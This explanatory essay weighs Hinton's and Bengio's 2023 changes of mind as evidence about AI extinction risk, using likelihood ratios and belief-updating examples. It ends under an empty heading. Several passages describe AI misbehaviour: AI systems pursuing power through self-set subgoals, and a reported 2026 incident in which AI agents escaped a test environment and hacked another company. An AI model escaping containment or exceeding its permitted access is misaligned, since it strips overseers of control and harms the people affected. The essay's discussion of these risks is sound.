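# Expert conversions and public endorsements as evidence about AI risk

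## What happened in 2023, and in what sense is it evidence?

In the debate about artificial intelligence, an expert conversion is a researcher's public change of mind, usually from little concern about extinction risk (the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans) to serious concern. An endorsement is a public act of support for a claim, such as signing an open letter. In the first half of 2023, both came from people who had built the technology, and people who want governments to act on the risk often cite them. This evidence has an obvious appeal for anyone who cannot follow the technical dispute, but it is difficult to rely on because some equally eminent researchers thought the fear absurd.

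### The laureates and the sequence

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. They won it for deep learning, which means training large networks of simple artificial neurons on examples instead of writing rules by hand. According to *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM, Hinton helped develop backpropagation, the algorithm that measures a network's error at its output and sends the correction back through the layers. LeCun developed the convolutional networks that made image and speech recognition efficient, and Bengio came up with word embeddings, patterns of neuron activity that stand for words. All three started working on neural networks when most of the field considered them a dead end.

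None of them talked about extinction in that profile. Bengio said human-level AI might take "a very long time", LeCun said the best systems had less common sense than a house cat, and Hinton worried about the misuse of autonomous weapons.

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model, which is a neural network trained to predict text. It soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025). OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to the company's announcement, *GPT-4*, the new model scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%.

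Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio signed on 29 March, according to Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded (*Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). Hinton did not sign, but on 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview in which he explained that he was leaving Google, where he had worked since 2013, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI (Prakash 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). He was 75 and gave his age as part of the reason for leaving (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

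On 30 May, Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that places extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two weeks later, at a press event in Paris, LeCun called the idea that AI poses a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (quoted in Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

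Two of the three laureates, Hinton and Bengio, had become alarmed, but LeCun had not. LeCun has everything an outsider admires in the other two, including the prize, the technical command, and the record of having been right about neural networks when the field was wrong. All three could try ChatGPT for themselves. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website, Bengio asked how colleagues who are generally rational and share humanist values can disagree so strongly.

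Most observers cannot settle the matter by checking the arguments. For example, they cannot judge whether Bengio is right that human-level AI would automatically lead to superhuman AI because computers can pass knowledge to one another so quickly. The experts also lack the usual evidence. Bengio conceded that nobody has experience of machines more capable than people, so nobody has statistics on what is safe. Hinton said in an interview for the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*, "Nobody really knows what's going to happen". A structural engineer who warns about a bridge, by contrast, can draw on thousands of earlier bridges. The laureates are experts in how neural networks learn, which is relevant to the question of extinction but not enough to answer it.

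### What makes an opinion evidence

TribLive's *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023), an Associated Press report of 2 May, listed Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky and the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger among the prominent people warning about AI, and added that the concerns of insiders were drawing particular attention. Giving insiders' warnings more weight is reasonable, and probability theory provides a way to state this idea exactly.

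An opinion is evidence for a claim only so far as the expert would have been less likely to voice it if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by the probability of the same observation if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the observation should not move belief at all. A higher ratio should move it towards the claim, and a ratio below 1 away from it. The rule for updating, which is Bayes' theorem in odds form, is one multiplication:

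odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer gives a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, to the claim that advanced AI will escape human control if development continues as it is. The observer then learns that a leading researcher has announced serious alarm. Perhaps such an announcement was twice as likely if the claim is true (a 40% chance) as if it is false (a 20% chance). The odds then double to 2 to 19, which is a probability of 2 ÷ 21, or about 9.5%.

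These inputs are only illustrative. For a given observer, the size of the update depends on the ratio between the two chances, so an announcement with chances of 4% and 2% would have moved the observer exactly as far. The final probability also depends heavily on the starting point. A ratio of 2 takes someone at 50% to about 67%, but someone at 0.1% only to 0.2%. Two people can therefore agree completely about how strong Hinton's alarm is as evidence and still end up with very different probabilities.

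Hearing no announcement is also evidence. With a 40% chance of an announcement if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't, the chances of silence are 60% and 80%. That is a ratio of 0.75, which should have lowered an observer's estimate from 5% to about 3.8%. Anyone who would raise their estimate after an alarm but not lower it at all after silence is counting only the evidence for danger. An expert's outright dismissal can also lower the estimate. If LeCun's dismissal had a ratio of one half, it would cancel one alarm with a ratio of 2 and return the observer to 5%, though the actual ratios may not offset each other exactly. An alarm or a dismissal has a ratio of about 1 if the researcher would have made it whatever the facts.

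The number of voices can mislead for the same reason. Taylor's article also covered a poll of 119 chief executives, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola, at a Yale summit that June. In the poll, 42% said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Their answers would probably have been much the same if the danger were negligible, since they would have read the same alarming news that spring. Some of the executives ran IT companies and may have known more, but the poll as a whole probably has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the view of one well-placed researcher could outweigh it.

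For a researcher's warning to have a likelihood ratio above 1, the facts about AI have to influence what the researcher believes, and that belief has to influence what the researcher says in public. Either link can fail without the other. Hinton told the interviewer for The Spectator Australia's *‘We may be history’* (2023) that he had been unable to sleep for months. If that is true, he meant what he said, but he could still be wrong about AI.

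Public statements are also useful as evidence only if they are reported accurately. At the end of May, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. LBC's *‘I feel lost’* (2023) carried the remark the same day, and Taylor repeated it two weeks later. Bengio denies ever saying it. He did tell the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity on doing something useful. That is a milder statement, and anyone who updated on the headline relied on a remark he denies making.

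Testimony of this sort is what philosophers call higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about who has judged the evidence and how well. An example is the fact that Bengio, after more than three decades in the field, grew worried when he looked at direct evidence about AI such as GPT-4's result on the bar exam. Higher-order evidence is most useful to people who cannot interpret the exam result on their own, and nearly everybody is in that position.

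Higher-order evidence includes facts that count against a judge's reliability, and Bengio volunteered several about himself. He had not expected ChatGPT's command of language. Years earlier, he had understood the case for existential risk from a draft of a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but had kept "somehow looking the other way". He thought it likely that cognitive biases were still affecting his reasoning. A reader could take these admissions as a sign of careful judgment or as a reason to discount his next forecast, and both responses seem partly right. Bengio himself advised aggregating all the views that are consistent with facts and logic, including those one disagrees with, which he called the Bayesian approach. Following that advice means weighing LeCun's dissent as well as Bengio's alarm.

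### Timeline, risk and policy

Before updating on an expert's statement, an observer has to know which claim it addressed. News reports in 2023 conflated three: a timeline claim (powerful AI is near), a risk claim (people may be unable to control it) and a policy claim (governments or companies should take some particular step). An expert who endorsed one of these did not necessarily endorse the others.

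The shifts on timelines are the easiest to measure because the converts gave numbers. Hinton told CBS in March 2023 that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might be "20 years or less", as Prakash reported. Bengio shortened his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Neither forecast is a warning in itself. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, said in April 2023 that AI would one day be far more capable than anything people had ever seen, but he compared it to fire, which humans had learned to harness.

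Treating testimony about timelines as direct evidence about risk can lead an observer to overestimate the risk. Suppose an observer gives a 30% chance to human-level AI within 20 years, and a 10% chance that people lose control of it if it comes. The chance of losing control within 20 years is then 3%. Testimony about timelines with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises the 30% to 46%, and the product to 4.6%. The 10% stays the same because the testimony has no bearing on it. Applying the same ratio directly to the 3% would give 5.8%.

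Goodyear's *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"* reports an interview in which Hinton said it was "conceivable" that advanced intelligence could take over, and that this "would mean the end of people". Calling an outcome conceivable is a much weaker claim than calling it likely, and it should change an observer's view less. Hinton also warned about dangers other than extinction in the first days of May. Prakash's account of the *New York Times* interview gives most of its space to fake text and images, "bad actors" and lost jobs, and someone could share all of those worries while thinking extinction far-fetched.

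LeCun said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people. He denied that this would happen soon and that people would be unable to keep such machines safe. He therefore cannot be cited in support of the view that superhuman AI is impossible, which all three laureates rejected.

The two converts disagreed about policy. Bengio signed the pause letter, although he said at the press conference that six months would not be enough. Hinton called a pause "utterly unrealistic" and said in the same interview that he was in the camp that sees an existential risk, according to The Star's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023). At a conference that week, he gave his reasons, recorded by Brown, as competition between Google and Microsoft and between the United States and China. Those are judgments about markets and geopolitics, and inventing a training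 algorithm gives him no special authority on either. LeCun's objection to keeping research "under lock and key" should be discounted for the same reason.

Hinton's missing signature is thus almost no evidence of how dangerous he thought AI was. It does not even show that he wanted development to go on at full speed. He doubted that anyone could make companies stop, but he also told the *New York Times* that they should not scale their systems up further until they had understood whether they could control them.

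## Why did Hinton and Bengio say they had changed their minds?

Hinton's alarm began with a comparison between brains and artificial neural networks. He told The Spectator Australia that for 49 of his 50 years of work on neural networks, he believed brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were producing. He also expected artificial networks to improve as they became more like brains, and he gave up that belief early in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people.

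Bengio changed his mind over the same winter and spring, and his reasons overlap with Hinton's only in part.

### Hinton's case for digital intelligence

Hinton set out the technical argument in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a public lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023. His abstract appears in *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a notice from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The argument starts from the fact that a digital program performs the same computation on any suitable machine. A neural network's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each artificial neuron influences the next. Anyone with the weights can load them onto a second machine, and the copy will behave identically.

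Copies can then divide up the reading. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in two copies, and training on different text would raise it by 0.02 in one and lower it by 0.01 in the other. The average change is +0.005, so both copies set the weight to 0.505. Once they have averaged the changes to every weight this way, each copy has learned something from text that only the other one read. Hinton asked BBC listeners to imagine 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever any one of them learns.

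Brains cannot pool knowledge this way because no two have the same wiring. If a physicist learns something, the change in her brain has no exact counterpart in a student's, so she has to explain it in words while the student slowly adjusts his own connections. Bengio puts the speed of spoken language at 39 bits per second. Hinton estimates that GPT-4 has about a trillion connections. Sending a 16-bit change for each connection would take 16 trillion bits, or about 13,000 years of speech. The comparison is unfair to people, since much of the information in those changes is redundant and a good sentence can convey far more than its bit count suggests. But the gap is so wide that correcting for this probably wouldn't close it.

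Hinton's other technical claim is about backpropagation, the algorithm behind those weight changes. After a language model guesses the next word of a text, the training program works backwards from the error, one layer at a time, using calculus to find how the error would change if each weight rose slightly. It then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process on more text. Without backpropagation, the program would have to test the weights one by one, which for a trillion weights would mean a trillion trials per step.

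Backpropagation needs an accurate model of what every layer computed. Digital chips provide one, but brains and low-power analog chips that exploit the quirks of their own circuits do not, so they need another way to learn. Hinton spent his last years at Google looking for such a method. The ones he tried worked in small networks, but backpropagation scaled up much better. He eventually wondered whether the reason was that digital systems were better learners, rather than any fault of his.

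He also pointed out, in the talk that Brown reported, that models like GPT-4 have far fewer connections than a human brain yet contain a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. This would be stronger evidence for backpropagation if the model and the person had read the same amount, but a language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of it. Hinton's failure to find a brain-like method that scales may also only mean that nobody has yet discovered the method brains use. The claim about sharing is much more secure, because engineers were already training large networks by averaging changes across copies. Hinton himself hedged the conclusion, writing in his abstract that digital computation is "probably far better at acquiring knowledge" and "may soon" be much more intelligent than people.

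Hinton was shocked that PaLM, a large language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. At a University of Toronto event, he named this and how fast machines can share what they learn as the two things that convinced him, according to Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*. To explain a joke, a system has to work out what a listener expects and how the punchline upsets it. The example is therefore decent evidence that PaLM was doing more than repeating phrases, but it isn't evidence about what a smarter system would do to people. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who shared the stage with Hinton, called his extinction warnings "an interesting thought experiment".

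Hinton thought intelligent AI systems could be dangerous partly because of the subgoals they would adopt. He told The Spectator Australia that people will let AI systems set their own subgoals because that makes the systems efficient. More power helps with almost any goal, he argued, so a system will tend to seek power whatever its owners asked for. He also worried that if several advanced AIs compete, natural selection will favor the one that makes the most copies of itself, and kindness to humans may not help it do so. AI safety researchers had been making the point about subgoals for years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

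Hinton greatly shortened his forecasts that spring but never settled on one number. He told the *New York Times*, in a remark quoted by The Decoder, that he had thought smarter-than-human AI was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". In an NPR interview, which Musto covered for Fox News, he again gave 30 to 50 years as his old estimate and said the new figure might be only five. The Spectator Australia quoted him as saying "maybe 20 years, maybe five years". These are conversational guesses and show little beyond the direction and rough size of the change.

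### Bengio's account

The draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) warned that machines might not behave as people intended, but it did not change Bengio's course. He still believed AI research was on a good path overall and needed only adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Loss of control seemed to him a problem for the distant future.

Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures, and he found some. It sometmes gave incoherent answers, which fitted his view that neural networks were still poor at "system 2" thinking, the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. He had spent nearly a decade trying to bring such reasoning into deep learning, and had argued in his papers that it needed ingredients existing systems lacked.

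Within a month or two Bengio was more impressed than disappointed, and with GPT-4 he saw clear progress on deliberate reasoning. He thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, longer training, and more or better data. This seems the most informative observation in either man's account, because he had published a specific reason to expect that scaling alone would fall short, and GPT-4 partly refuted it.

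He also had a private reason for shortening his timeline. For more than two years he had been developing a new way to train large networks, which he thought could close the remaining gap in reasoning. If GPT-4 had covered part of the distance and his method might cover the rest, human-level AI could no longer be "decades to centuries" away. His new range of 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, was remarkably narrow for someone who had recently allowed for centuries. It runs from August 2028 to August 2043, so it is too early to score. Inventors tend to be optimistic about their inventions, and outsiders cannot check how much of his estimate rested on hopes for an unproven method.

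Bengio credited Hinton's Cambridge talk for the step in his reasoning from human-level to superhuman AI. He then turned to misuse, arguing that a few instructions or a little extra training could turn a harmless model into a malicious one at almost no cost. AutoGPT, a program that let a language model pursue goals on the internet, showed how easily someone could turn a chatbot into an agent. He said he started reading more about AI safety only after this, and he concluded that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

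Bengio was unusually open about his feelings. He wrote that the conclusion was painful because it called the value of his work into question, and that he constantly thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. These feelings aren't evidence about AI, but they help explain when he changed his mind. Bengio said that he had understood Russell's arguments intellectually in 2019 but had not digested what they meant for him and his career. His wish to think well of his work could have made him underestimate the danger for years, and fear for his family could later have made him overestimate it. Outsiders can't easily tell which bias was larger.

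### How much of the new evidence was about control?

Almost all of Hinton and Bengio's new observations were about what AI could do and how soon it might do more. These included PaLM's joke, ChatGPT's fluency, GPT-4's reasoning and the failure of Hinton's brain-like algorithms. Hinton also gave more weight to sharing between copies, which was an old engineering practice. The arguments that a very capable system might escape control were even older, and neither man reported an experiment or incident that had strengthened them.

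A researcher can become seriously alarmed just because AI has improved and he expects powerful AI sooner. Suppose he has always given a 20% chance that smarter-than-human AI would wipe people out if it came. While he thinks such AI is 30 to 50 years off, he might put the chance of its arriving within a decade at 5%, so the chance of extinction in that decade is 1%. If he raises the 5% to 50%, the chance of extinction rises to 10%, even though his opinion about control has not changed. These figures are invented, but they fit the pattern of both accounts. An observer who already expected powerful AI soon should therefore learn less from the two conversions than one who thought it was a century away.

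Capability and control are linked in some ways. A more intelligent system is probably harder to supervise. As Hinton put it in the talk that Brown reported, "Smart things can outsmart us". AutoGPT also has some bearing on control, since it undermined the comforting idea that language models would only ever answer questions.

Before 2023, Bengio and his colleagues assumed that human-level AI would look quite different from existing systems, which made it difficult to design safety mechanisms in advance. If a scaled-up version of GPT-4 could get most of the way to human-level AI, safety researchers can experiment now on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. That should make control somewhat easier, although there may be less time for the research. Bengio's essay doesn't discuss this possible benefit.

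His conclusion that nobody knows how to make an agent controllable describes the state of research in 2023. A colleague could accept it and still expect a solution before anyone needs it. Hinton himself said in a University of Toronto interview, which the Schwartz Reisman Institute republished, that people might manage to keep smarter machines benevolent, then added, "But maybe not."

### What they believed before 2023

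Hinton told The Spectator Australia that he had "always kind of ignored the existential threat". That fairly summarised his priorities, but he had thought about controlling AI well before he said this. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, recounts a conversation in which Hinton said he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He was still pessimistic because he thought political systems would use the technology to terrorise people. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, though he mentioned a baby and its mother as an exception.

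Hinton gave The Spectator Australia the same exception in 2023, explaining that evolution has wired mothers so that they cannot stand a baby's crying. So he was already pessimistic about controlling AI in 2015, but did not see the problem as urgent then. By 2023, he had shortened his forecast by decades.

Hinton's other worries before 2023 were about misuse. When the writer Martin Ford interviewed him for a 2018 book, he brought up voter manipulation and the damage done by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. *An excerpt from Martin Ford's excellent Architects of Intelligence* (2019) includes the exchange. Ford also raised a 2017 interview in which Hinton had said he was suspicious of backpropagation. By 2023 Hinton thought backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does, a real reversal on a question where he is as expert as anyone.

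Bengio had also acknowledged the issue in public. In 2017 he signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a Future of Life Institute conference and called for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI. He thought it was good that some people studied safety, and he worked on an ethical declaration in Montreal and for an international partnership on responsible AI. He therefore went from seeing loss of control as a remote worry to seeing it as an urgent one.

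He changed his mind more completely about the value of his own field. Until 2023 he believed AI research was good for society on balance and had never considered whether researchers should keep some code private. By August he thought the field, himself included, had been racing to build systems it could not make safe.

### Their estimates up to late 2026

Hinton has given several probabilities of disaster since 2023, in response to different questions. In May 2023 an interviewer for The Spectator Australia pressed him on the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people. He said he didn't want to give a number, then offered 50%, reasoning that this is what one should say about two alternatives one barely understands. He credited the rule to Blaise Pascal and called his own summary of it "very sloppy". The rule is a bad guide because it assigns 50% to anything nobody understands, and the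 probability changes with the number of alternatives one lists.

Later, in a question-and-answer session with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, he put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%. He said he was still inclined towards 50%, because he thought nobody had a clue, but had lowered his estimate because other people believed they did. The lower figure therefore already reflects his colleagues' opinions, and averaging it with their estimates would count those opinions twice.

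After winning the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that there was a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years. He warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

The BBC's Newsnight interviewed Hinton on 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton whether he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable*. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he also said that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1% and that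 nobody knew how to give a sensible figure. Because Derbyshire had suggested the 10% figure, someone who believed 5% or 25% could have given the same answer, so the exchange shows little more than that his estimate was not very low.

If a 20% risk is spread evenly over 20 years, the risk in the first ten is about 10.6%, almost exactly the number he accepted on Newsnight. The Newsnight question was about the death of all humans, which is a narrower outcome than catastrophic harm, so if anything he had become slightly more worried. The figures therefore also don't show a steady decline from 50% to 10%.

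His timeline did shorten. In February 2024 he gave a probability of 0.5 that AI would become smarter than people within 20 years, or by 2044, according to Analytics India Magazine. Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reports that he said on Newsnight that he now thought it was perhaps ten years away, perhaps less. If that is also a midpoint, it falls in 2036 at the latest, and his best guess moved about eight years earlier over two and a half years.

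Hinton has become more doubtful that building AI was wise. In a tweet on 5 May 2023, quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that "we should continue to develop it" because of the possible benefits, while putting comparable resources into safety. By autumn 2026 he was telling the *Guardian* that people might have been better off if they had never developed AI, though he rejected the label "doomer" (Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* carried the interview in Romanian). He had also grown impatient with the companies, telling Fortune (2026) that someone who wanted to make a trillion dollars quickly would just build a huge computer, whereas someone interested in humanity's future would try many ways of making AI kinder.

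Hinton has become a little more hopeful that a solution exists. In 2023 he had none to offer. By August 2025 he was proposing to give AI something like maternal instincts, according to *Godfather of AI Proposes Maternal Programming Amid Dire Warnings for Humanity* (Shein, 2025). He had turned his one example of a less intelligent creature controlling a more intelligent one into a proposed research programme. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reported that in September 2026 he was still asking for money to find out whether anyone could create AIs that "always like us more than they like themselves".

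Bengio has moved in a similar direction. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal that is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without having goals of its own. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him considerably more optimistic. He was optimistic about what is technically possible, but a company would still have to choose the safer design over a more profitable one. Anyone who raised their estimate of AI risk because of Bengio's alarm in 2023 should also give some weight to his later optimism, though he is again judging a method of his own.

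Hinton's public statements have also become more deliberate. In a documentary he said that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it for this cause. In October 2026 he told the *Guardian* that he gives numbers to convey that the risk is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reproduces his remark that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Since he now sees raising the alarm as his job, an observer learns very little from another interview in which he does so, unless he brings new evidence.

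In that interview, Hinton cited an incident from that summer in which hundreds of AI agents escaped a cybersecurity test environment at OpenAI and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. He said that this sort of thing "used to be the domain of science fiction" and compared it to the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The incident falls far short of agents seeking power over people, but it is direct evidence that a leading company could not contain its own systems. Neither Hinton nor Bengio could cite anything comparable in 2023.

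## What does a change of mind show that a long-held view does not?

Before 2023, Bengio accepted the arguments that many AI researchers use to dismiss extinction risk. In his essay, he recalls believing that the systems in his lab were too incompetent to threaten anyone, and that society would benefit greatly from AI well before it reached human level. Because he had once believed these arguments, critics can't explain his later rejection of them by saying he never understood them.

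Converts deserve extra weight mainly because they have held both views and usually had a motive to keep the old one, such as Bengio's wish to think well of his work. If they changed their minds in spite of that, they probably came across evidence or an argument they found strong. Someone who has always been worried may never have taken the other side seriously, and outsiders can't easily check whether they did.

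A change of mind also shows how strong the expert found the new evidence. Suppose two equally able researchers both put the chance of extinction at 20%, but one has said so for ten years and the other was at 1% until last winter. The first researcher's figure mixes her evidence with her starting assumptions, and an outsider can't separate the two. The second researcher's odds rose from 1:99 to 1:4, so he judged the new evidence to be about 25 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. An observer who trusted his judgment completely, and had not yet counted any of that evidence, could multiply her own odds by about 25.

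Hardly anyone should trust a convert that much. If his current view is right, his earlier estimate of 1% was far too low, on a subject close to his life's work. Hinton conceded something similar in remarks to the *New York Times*, quoted in Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He said that "a few people believed" AI could get smarter than people, while he thought it was way off. Those few reached that view without ChatGPT persuading them, which is a reason to trust them more than Hinton on this question.

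A convert may also have overreacted to one vivid experience. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. A researcher who raised his estimate of extinction risk because PaLM could explain a joke would therefore tend to raise it too much. Researchers who were unmoved by GPT-4 may have reacted too little, if its reasoning was strong evidence that powerful AI was near.

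### Counting the experts who did not convert

Suppose an expert has a 10% chance of converting within a few years if the extinction risk is high, and a 3% chance if it is low. The 3% allows for conversions that come from mistakes, vivid experiences or the influence of friends. One conversion has a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, and raises a 5% probability that the risk is high to about 15%.

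When an expert studies the same evidence and stays unworried, that should lower the estimate. The chance of an expert staying unworried is 90% if the risk is high and 97% if it is low, a ratio of 0.93. One such expert lowers the estimate only from 15% to 14%, but the ratios multiply, so about sixteen independent non-conversions cancel one conversion.

All of these inputs are invented, and the result is sensitive to them:

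| Chance of converting if risk is high | Chance if risk is low | Ratio for one conversion | A 5% belief becomes | Non-conversions that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 3.3 | 15% | 16 |
| 10% | 6% | 1.7 | 8% | 12 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 34% | 24 |
| 30% | 9% | 3.3 | 15% | 5 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 3.3 | 15% | 171 |

In the last two rows a conversion is as strong as in the first, but the number of non-conversions needed to cancel it rises from 5 to 171. Experts who keep their view provide real reassurance if people in their field change their minds easily, but very little if they almost never do. Rarity by itself only weakens the evidence from experts who didn't convert. It doesn't raise the ratio for a conversion, although people sometimes argue that conversions are powerful evidence because they are rare.

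The choice of group matters even more. Two of the three Turing laureates converted. If the three are independent, the first row of the table gives a combined ratio of 3.3 × 3.3 × 0.93, or about 10, which raises a 5% belief to 35%. If the laureates belong to a group of forty comparable experts and nobody else in it converted, the combined ratio falls to about 0.64, and the 5% belief drops to about 3%. Two conversions now count as evidence of safety because the observer expected four out of forty if the risk was high and about one if it was low, and two is closer to one.

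Deciding who belongs in the forty is difficult. A comparable expert must have been unworried before 2023, have looked seriously at the new evidence, and be someone who would have spoken up after changing his mind. This excludes researchers who never thought about the question, because their failure to convert gives an observer no information, and those who were already worried, because they could not have converted in this direction.

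### Why rational beliefs should not drift

A rational person can't expect to change her mind in a particular direction. If Hinton could have foreseen in 2022 that he would be much more worried within a year, he would already have had a reason to be more worried then. A rational person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

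The rule also applies to people who follow the experts. Suppose an observer puts the risk at 6%, gives an even chance that another eminent researcher will convert within a year, and would raise her estimate to 10% if that happened. She then has to lower it to 2% if it doesn't, so that the two outcomes average 6%. If she would stay at 6% instead, she expects to become more worried on average, and she should raise her estimate part of the way to 10% now.

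Hinton advised people to compare AI with what it was five years earlier, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards", as Popular Science reported. This can be good advice about capabilities, which may rise predictably for years. But someone who follows it has already included the expected improvement in her estimate, so a new model that only matches the trend should not make her more worried.

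Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the martingale property into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right belief was. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability a person gives to an event. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the person is certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For a rational person, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

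Their example is a person estimating the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 4/16, or 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals her initial uncertainty. The amount of movement varies from case to case, but someone who keeps making large swings without becoming more certain is probably overreacting to news or forgetting what she knew before.

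Real forecasters do revise their forecasts too much. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests that the tendency is a personal trait. This gives some reason to check whether a convert has made other large swings. Hinton's reversal on backpropagation may be a second large swing, although he made it together with his change of view on the danger.

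The martingale property also limits how often large conversions can happen. A rational person who puts the risk at 1% has at most a one-in-twenty chance of later reaching 20%, because a one-in-twenty chance of being at 20% already accounts for the whole 1%. Her chance of reaching 50% is at most one in fifty. So when a researcher makes such a jump, either something happened that he thought very unlikely, or the 1% was never a considered estimate.

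The second explanation fits Hinton and Bengio better. Hinton said that he had ignored the existential threat, and Bengio that he had not digested it. Neither described having spent years defending a carefully calculated low estimate. So part of what changed in 2023 was that they started paying attention, and that part shouldn't change the view of an observer who already was. Bengio also seems to have underreacted at first and caught up later, since he had read Russell's argument by 2019 but only acted on it four years later.

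The test is much less useful for people who never change their minds. Augenblick and Rabin point out that very small changes in one person's beliefs can't show that she is irrational, because she may not have received any important evidence. An expert who has held the same opinion for twenty years may be stubborn, or may have been right from early on.

### Testimony against interest

The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in a 1985 model that a rational decision maker can benefit from consulting a biased adviser. Myers (1998) applied the idea to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. If an adviser who normally favours a policy opposes it, his warning can reveal something that a neutral adviser's could not.

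An engineer who loves a project might approve it 90% of the time when it is safe and 60% of the time when it is not. His approval is weak evidence of safety, because it is only 1.5 times as likely if the project is safe. His objection is much stronger evidence of danger, because he objects 40% of the time when the project is unsafe and only 10% of the time when it is safe, a ratio of 4. For a neutral engineer who is right 75% of the time, the ratio is 3 whether she approves or objects. The enthusiast's objection is therefore stronger evidence than hers, though his approval is weaker.

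Hinton and Bengio resembled the enthusiast in early 2023. Both had spent their careers on neural networks and had good reason to think well of them. For the same reason, their calm before 2023 was weak evidence of safety, and people were wrong to cite it then. But an adviser's warning has this extra force only while he still leans the other way. Hinton now campaigns on the danger, so news that he had become much less worried would be more surprising than another warning.

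### When experts care about looking able

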